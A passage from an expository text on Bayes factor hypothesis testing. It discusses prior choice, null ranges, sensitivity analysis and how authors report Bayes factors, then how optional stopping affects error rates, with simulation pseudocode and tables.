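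In *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless*, Schimmack objects to the null hypothesis itself, arguing that no data can show that a difference is exactly zero. His example, taken from a tutorial by Dienes, compares 30 autistic people with 30 controls on a new task. The standardised difference is 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.45, and the default BF10 is 0.27. Schimmack asks how a study with a standard error four times the size of its estimate could show that the true effect is zero. He understates the uncertainty. With 30 people per group, the standard error is about 0.26 rather than the 0.2 he uses, and the interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.56.

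Both of these small studies become inconclusive under an informed prior. By a normal approximation, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a BF01 of about 1.4 for the pointing experiment and 1.5 for Schimmack's example. The default prior made weak evidence about small effects look like support for H0 because it included many large effects that the data could easily reject.

### A null hypothesis that covers a range

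Schimmack's remedy is to let the null cover all effects too small to matter. Either a Bayesian or a frequentist method can test this null. It is more realistic, and support for it means that the effect is negligible. But a wide H1 is still a problem.

In the running example with n = 100, suppose H0 covers all effects between −0.1 and 0.1, and H1 covers all others. Within each range, effects keep the relative probabilities of the original analysis prior. For k = 3, the results are:

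| Standard deviation of the original prior | Supports H0 if the effect is 0 | Supports H0 if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 16% |

Support for H0 at an effect of 0.1 is no longer a mistake, because 0.1 lies on the edge of the null range. But with the wide prior, false support at 0.2 has risen from 33% to 43%, because the null now includes effects close to 0.2 while most of the prior under H1 is still far from it. A researcher who adopts a range therefore still has to choose a sensible H1 and also has to justify the limits of the range, as with an equivalence margin.

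In a newer post, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, Schimmack aims the criticism at conventional priors and says explicitly that it does not apply to Bayesian statistics in general. He gives the example that if psychotherapy has a small average benefit, a correctly computed Bayesian analysis could still favor a model with no effect. He also notes that a treatment with an average effect of zero can still help some people and harm others. A null range around the average would not solve that problem.

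### An informed prior in a real experiment

The reading experiment by Lago and colleagues shows how much an informed prior can matter. In ungrammatical sentences such as "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen", people often read the verb faster when the nearby noun is plural, like the verb, than when it is singular. Schad and colleagues tested for this difference in data from 32 people.

With a prior from a meta-analysis, centred on an effect of −0.027 on the logarithmic scale, BF10 was about 6.7. Ten normal priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.4, all gave inconclusive Bayes factors at k = 3. These Bayes factors slightly favoured an effect under the narrower priors, most strongly at a standard deviation of 0.03, and slightly favoured H0 under the wider ones.

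The informed prior gave a clearer result because it predicted the direction and approximate size of the effect, and the data matched both. Schad and colleagues cite this kind of prior as the answer to Simonsohn. But the BF10 of 6.7 is evidence for an effect like the one in the meta-analysis, and a reader who distrusts the meta-analysis has no reason to accept this H1.

An informed prior doesn't prevent false support for H0 either. Schad and colleagues fitted a model that included the effect to Lago's data and simulated 50 data sets from it. With the informed prior, BF10 ranged from below 1/3 to above 10. An informed prior centred away from zero can produce more support for H0 than a prior centred on zero, because an estimate near zero is less probable under it.

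Schad and colleagues also compared ten data sets from studies of the same effect. All ten estimates were in the expected direction. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4, nine of the ten data sets gave a BF01 above 3, and two gave a BF01 above 10. An effect of 0.4 would more than double reading times in one condition, which is unrealistic for this kind of experiment. When they combined the ten estimates in a meta-analysis, BF10 was above 100. If the combined result is right, a researcher using the wide prior would have drawn the wrong conclusion from nine of the ten studies.

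### Varying the prior

Researchers who can't defend a single prior can compute the Bayes factor for a range of priors. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the running example with n = 100 and z = 1, BF01 is 1.1 for a prior standard deviation of 0.1, 2.0 for 0.3, 6.1 for 1 and 12 for 2. With k = 3, the verdict changes from inconclusive to H0 at a prior standard deviation of about 0.47. Readers can then see which effect sizes the support for H0 depends on.

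*On Bayes factor functions* recommends reporting the whole curve, plotted against the effect size on which each H1 is centred, instead of a single Bayes factor. For the same data, with non-local priors, the evidence favours H0 by more than 2.7 to 1 over any H1 centred on an effect above 0.12. The ratio exceeds 20 to 1 for effects above 0.32 and about 150 to 1 for effects above 0.50. Reporting the curve answers much of Simonsohn's complaint about uninformative studies, because readers can see that the data are strong evidence against large effects and hardly any evidence against small ones.

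For complex models, each point on such a curve normally requires fitting the model again. Bartoš and colleagues found a way to get the whole curve from one additional fit. They treat the width of the prior, w, as another unknown parameter and give every width in the chosen range the same prior density. The Bayes factor at any width then follows from the one at a reference width w0:

BF10(w) = BF10(w0) × (posterior density of w) / (posterior density of w0).

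One important standard for a Bayes factor analysis is that modest changes to the prior don't change the conclusion. An example in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, meets this standard. For a trial with 100 pupils, prior standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give BF10 values of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.3, all inconclusive at k = 3.

Other results depend more on the prior width. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* proves that for every result with p < .05 in the running example, some widths favour H1 and others favour H0. In its example with n = 50 and z = 2, a prior standard deviation of 0.8 gives a BF01 of 0.83 and one of 1.5 gives 1.47. Both values are inconclusive under the three-way rule, so the decision doesn't reverse here, but it can in larger samples. With n = 1,000 and z = 2.2, a prior standard deviation of 0.06 gives a BF10 of 3.1, while one of 1.1 gives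 a BF01 of 3.1.

Authors also have to choose a relevant range of widths. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI about conspiracy beliefs, compared several versions of the conversation with a baseline version. For one of them, BF01 was 4.56, 9.11 and 17.70 at prior standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40, so each doubling of the width roughly doubled the support for H0 from the same data. The study reports that the pattern doesn't depend on the width. The direction never changed, but with k = 3 the verdict changed for a version with shorter answers, where BF01 was 2.11 at the narrowest width and 4.33 at the next. The observed difference for that version was only 2.7 points, and the analysis included no prior narrower than 10.

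A researcher could also draw a conclusion only if the Bayes factor supports it for every prior in the range. In the running example with n = 100, suppose the Bayes factor must pass the threshold of 3 for every prior standard deviation from 0.3 to 1. The narrowest prior then sets the cut-off for H0 and the widest sets the cut-off for H1. The rule falsely supports H0 in 4% of data sets when the effect is 0.2, and falsely rejects it in 0.9% when the effect is zero. Each rate is the lower of the two that the narrowest and widest priors give on their own. But about 70% of data sets are inconclusive, whether the effect is zero or 0.2.

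### How authors report Bayes factors

These safeguards work only if authors state their H1 and readers remember it. A team of methodologists checked 167 articles published since 2010 in psychology and related fields, and found at least one questionable use of Bayes factors in 89% of them.

| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presents the Bayes factor as evidence for one hypothesis without mentioning the comparison | 62% |
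| Concludes from the Bayes factor that an effect exists or doesn't exist | 35% |
| Doesn't report which priors were used | 30% |
| Interprets the Bayes factor as the posterior odds | 20% |
| Treats an inconclusive Bayes factor as evidence of no effect | 4% |

Another 35% of the articles justified the prior only by calling it the default. The articles came from database searches, so the percentages may not hold for all of psychology. But the low figure in the last row suggests that most authors distinguish inconclusive results from support for H0. Far more authors leave out the H1 on which that support depends than confuse the two.

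## Analysing the data more than once

The error rates so far apply when the researcher analyses the data once, at a planned sample size, but many researchers look earlier. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (Sanborn and Hills, 2014) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted collecting more data after checking whether a result was significant, and 22% admitted stopping early because they had found what they were looking for. Optional stopping means deciding whether to continue collecting data based on the results so far. It can save time and money, but it changes the error rates of both rules.

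### Simulating whole sequences

To count these errors, the researcher has to simulate the looks as well as the data. Each run produces a full sequence of observations, up to the largest sample the researcher would collect. The program then goes through the planned looks in order and stops at the first one that gives a verdict. For the running example with five looks:

```
looks = 20, 40, 60, 80, 100

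for truth in (H0, H1):
    repeat M times:
        d = 0 under H0, or a value from the design prior
        x = 100 draws from Normal(mean = d, sd = 1)
        verdict = "neither";  n_stop = 100
        for n in looks:
            z  = sqrt(n) * mean(first n values of x)
            BF = (1 + n)^(-1/2) * exp((z^2 / 2) * n / (n + 1))
            if BF >= k:    verdict = "H1";  n_stop = n;  leave loop
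            if BF <= 1/k:  verdict = "H0";  n_stop = n;  leave loop
        save truth, d, verdict, n_stop
```

Each look uses all the data collected so far. The sample size at stopping now varies between runs, so the researcher reports its average and spread, along with the share of runs that end in each of the three verdicts. To compare the two rules, the program applies the p-value rule to the same sequences, with its own stopping point.

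### What repeated looks do to the p-value rule

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often a researcher would reject a true null hypothesis by testing after every equal-sized batch of data and stopping as soon as p is below .05. Sanborn and Hills reproduce their figures.

| Number of looks | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
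| 50 | 32% |

Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate is lower here because successive looks share most of their data. But it approaches 100% as more data are collected and tested, because even when H0 is true, z will eventually go above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Group sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, correct for repeated looks at the data by using stricter cut-offs. The researcher fixes the maximum sample size and chooses cut-offs that keep the false-rejection rate across all looks at 5%. With five equally spaced looks, the Pocock boundary is z = 2.41 at every look, which corresponds to p = .016. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look, so stopping early requires extreme data, but the final cut-off is close to the usual 1.96.

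Under the Pocock boundary, a researcher who gets p = .03 at the final look cannot reject the null hypothesis, but could have rejected it with the same data after looking only once. Pawel and Held note in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* that many practitioners find this hard to accept.

### Why the Bayes factor rule limits false rejections

The Bayes factor rule needs no such correction to keep false rejections below a known limit. The 1/k limit for a single analysis also applies to the chance that BF10 ever reaches k, however often the researcher analyses the data.

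The reason is that BF10 is a martingale when H0 is true: its expected next value equals its present value. Let f0(x) be the density of the next observation under H0, and f1(x | past) its density under H1, given the data so far. The new observation multiplies BF10 by f1(x | past)/f0(x). If H0 is true, the average of this factor is

∫ [f1(x | past)/f0(x)] f0(x) dx = ∫ f1(x | past) dx = 1.

For example, let H0 be that a coin is fair, and let H1 give every probability of heads from 0 to 1 the same density. After one toss, BF10 is 1. If that toss was heads, the probability of a second head is 2/3 under H1 and 1/2 under H0, so BF10 becomes 4/3 after another head and 2/3 after a tail. If the coin is fair, these two values are equally likely and average 1.

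The limit follows in a few lines. BF10 is 1 before any data. Suppose the researcher stops when BF10 reaches k, or at some maximum sample size if it never does. Each new observation leaves the average unchanged and stopping only freezes a value, so the average BF10 at stopping is still 1. Let q be the share of null sequences that reached k. Because BF10 is never negative, the average is at least q × k, so

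q ≤ 1/k.

This holds for any maximum, so it also holds without one. The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average under H0 is at most 1. Under a simple H0, BF10 is an e-value whatever rule the researcher uses to stop. A growing literature on "anytime-valid" tests builds on this property.

The limit of 1/k, which was far above the actual error rates with a single look, is much closer to them with many looks. Schultzberg and Frånberg, in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulated comparisons of two product versions with up to 100 looks and a threshold of k = 20. When there was no true difference, the new version was wrongly declared better in 1.6% to 1.9% of runs, depending on the prior, compared with a limit of 2.5% for errors in that direction. The rates come close to the limit because,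 with frequent looks, a researcher stops when BF10 has only just passed k. In the same simulation, stopping when the one-sided p-value fell below .05 gave an error rate of 30.3%.

Schultzberg and Frånberg also compared the Bayes factor rule with a group sequential test, for a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and at most 1,000 observations per group. The O'Brien–Fleming design with 14 looks detected the effect in 99.6% of runs, and the Bayes factor rule with a normal prior in 94.1%. They attribute the gap to the shape of the cut-offs. The O'Brien–Fleming cut-off falls towards that of an ordinary test, so weak evidence can still lead to rejection at later looks, while the Bayes factor cut-off on z keeps rising. But the Bayes factor rule also had a lower false-rejection rate (1.1% against 5.1%), so part of the difference in power comes from its stricter threshold.

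### When the limit does not hold

The derivation holds only if the analysis prior has a total probability of 1 and is fixed before the data arrive. Some default priors fail the second condition. De Heide and Grünwald describe a regression of plant growth on fertilizer dose, with a popular default prior whose width depends on the doses in the experiment. A researcher who planned 40 pots but analyses the data after 23 could use the prior for either number, and the two priors give different Bayes factors. If the prior changes between analyses, H1 changes too, and BF10 is no longer a martingale.

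The null must also either be simple, meaning that it leaves no parameter open, or have suitable priors on its open parameters. The default Bayesian t-test meets this condition because the usual prior on the unknown standard deviation preserves the limit whatever the true value. The default Bayes factors for comparing two proportions do not, but de Heide and Grünwald point to a different e-value for that problem that controls the false-rejection rate.

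Even when every condition holds, the limit covers only false rejections of H0. Exchanging the hypotheses gives a limit on how often the researcher ever wrongly decides for H0, but that limit holds only on average over the analysis prior. Sanborn and Hills simulated a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, using the hypotheses from the coin example above and a threshold of 10. One simulated experimenter stopped only for "fair" and another only for "biased". With up to 200 tosses, the first experimenter reached the wrong conclusion, "fair", more often than the second reached the correct one.

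Pawel and Held show a single simulated sequence in which this matters. The data were simulated under H1, but BF01 passed 3 after about 20 observations. After about 50, the evidence shifted towards H1, and BF10 soon passed 3 and then 10. A researcher who looked after 20 observations would have stopped and chosen H0, while one who first looked after 60 would have correctly chosen H1.

### Exact rates without simulation

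Simulating many looks can be slow, because each run may need dozens of Bayes factors. Pawel and Held avoid the simulation by turning the thresholds into cut-offs on z at every look, as in the running example. Each way of stopping then corresponds to a region of z values with straight edges. The z values at successive looks have a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between the looks at n and m observations, where n < m, is √(n/m).

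With k = 3 and looks at 50 and 100 observations, the researcher continues after the first look if |z| is between 1.33 and 2.50, and decides for H1 at the second if |z| is above 2.62. The probability that both happen is the integral of a two-dimensional normal density over the rectangles that match these ranges. In a two-sided test, the number of rectangles doubles with each look, but Pawel and Held had no numerical trouble with ten looks.

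Applied to the running example, the method gives these rates:

| | No effect, one look at 100 | No effect, looks at 50 and 100 | d = 0.2, one look at 100 | d = 0.2, looks at 50 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for H1 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 27% | 27% |
| Decide for neither | 11% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Decide for H0 | 88% | 93% | 33% | 53% |
| Average sample size | 100 | 59 | 100 | 70 |

The false-rejection rate doubles but stays far below the limit of 33%. When the effect is 0.2, the early look leaves power unchanged but turns half of the inconclusive results into false support for H0 (last column). A researcher concerned about this error can start looking later or require more evidence before stopping in favour of H0.

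One of Pawel and Held's applications is a design by Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers for a one-sided default t-test. The researcher analyses the data after every new pair of participants, from 40 to 100 per group, which makes 61 analyses. Data collection stops in favour of H1 if BF10 reaches 30 and in favour of H0 if BF01 reaches 6. The design prior for the standardised effect is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

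| | Real effect, calculated | Real effect, simulated | No effect, calculated | No effect, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for H1 | 70.3% | 70.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Stop for H0 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| Average sample size per group | 69.4 | 69 | 65.9 | 66 |

The calculation took a few seconds and the simulation about 20 minutes. The average sample is about a third smaller than the maximum of 100, and misleading evidence is rare, although over a quarter of experiments reach the maximum without a decision. The two methods agree closely except on the false-rejection rate, which is 0% in the calculation and 0.6% in the simulation. The calculation treats t statistics as normally distributed, which makes extreme values too rare and may explain part of the gap. Simulation is still a useful check on such small rates, and it is still necessary for small samples of yes-or-no data, where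 the normal approximation can fail.

### Setting a maximum sample size

Schultzberg and Frånberg give two reasons to plan a maximum sample size, even though the limit on false rejections holds however long the study runs. The first is that a study of a very small effect can otherwise continue almost indefinitely, at a cost nobody can state in advance. The second is that if the maximum is too low, the studies that stop for H1 are mostly those in which chance inflated the effect. In the running example with k = 3, stopping for H1 at 20 observations requires a sample mean of about 0.52 or more in either direction. If the true effect is 0.2, every such study overestimates the size of the effect by a factor of more than 2.5.

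They recommend using Bayes factor design analysis to choose the maximum sample size, considering a range of plausible effects. When a study of a real effect reaches that maximum without a decision, the effect counts as missed, and the limits on misleading evidence do not apply to these misses.

The Low-PV trial, which tested a drug for a blood disorder, had three planned looks, at 50, 100 and 150 patients. It stopped after the second because z had crossed a group sequential boundary. Pawel and Held reanalysed the trial, taking as H1 the investigators' assumption that the drug triples the odds of a response. BF10 was 9.2 at the first look and 27.9 at the second, so a threshold of 10 would also have stopped the trial at the second look.

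They then replanned the trial with this threshold. With 75 patients per group, the chance of reaching the correct verdict by the third look was between 80% and 90% under either hypothesis. Raising that chance to 90% would take a maximum of 87 patients per group if the drug did nothing and 102 if it worked as assumed. Adding looks raised the chance of a correct verdict when the maximum was small but lowered it when the maximum was above about 110 per group, because each extra look was another opportunity to stop on misleading evidence.

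### The dispute over optional stopping

Rouder argues that optional stopping is acceptable because it does not change what a Bayes factor means. He simulated the model of the running example, with effects drawn from the analysis prior in half of the runs, and stopped each run at a Bayes factor of 10 in either direction or at 25 observations. He then grouped the runs by their final Bayes factor. Among runs with a given BF10, the ratio of H1 runs to H0 runs matched that value. The ratio still matched when he stopped at p below .05, which raised the false-rejection rate of the p-value rule to 11.5%.

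This works because whether a researcher stops depends only on the data. As Bayarri and colleagues explain, a stopping rule makes some data sets more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses, so that factor cancels in the ratio.

Sanborn and Hills accept all of this but object that a researcher can still use the stopping rule to get the desired verdict. In their starkest example, one hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other is that it lands heads 25% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor for the first hypothesis by three and each tail divides it by three, so it swings widely in both directions. An experimenter who checks after every toss from the 20th to the 200th has a better than even chance of obtaining 100-to-1 evidence for whichever hypothesis they prefer.

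Rouder replies that both hypotheses in this example are so wrong that their odds are uninformative, and that Sanborn and Hills mistakenly judge Bayesian results under a hypothetical truth instead of given the data. He is right about the example, but a researcher with real data does not know whether both hypotheses are badly wrong. False support for H0 also arises with the 55% coin, even though H1 includes the truth.

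De Heide and Grünwald question whether drawing effects from the prior is relevant when nobody believes the prior. The default prior in their t-test implies a chance of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertilizer would make two-metre corn grow to eight metres on average. When they fixed the true effect at 0.3 instead, the Bayes factors roughly matched the observed ratios with a fixed sample of 10, but matched them much less well when sampling stopped once the evidence reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25.

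In the running example, suppose half of all runs have no effect and half have an effect of 0.3. Among runs that stop with a BF10 of exactly 10, those with an effect outnumber those without by only 4.5 to 1 if they stop after 10 observations, but by about 12 to 1 if they stop after 25. A researcher who stops early therefore has weaker evidence for this particular effect than the Bayes factor indicates.

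However, the earlier simulations with fixed effects showed that the mismatch also occurs with a single look whenever the design prior differs from the analysis prior. Repeated looks add to the mismatch by mixing sample sizes at which it differs.

A researcher who believes the analysis prior can follow Rouder, who adds that researchers should preferably make the stopping rule public before they collect data. Most researchers use default priors. Error rates at fixed effects matter to them, so their simulations have to include the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald recommend tests based on e-values for researchers who want to stop when they like and still control false rejections.
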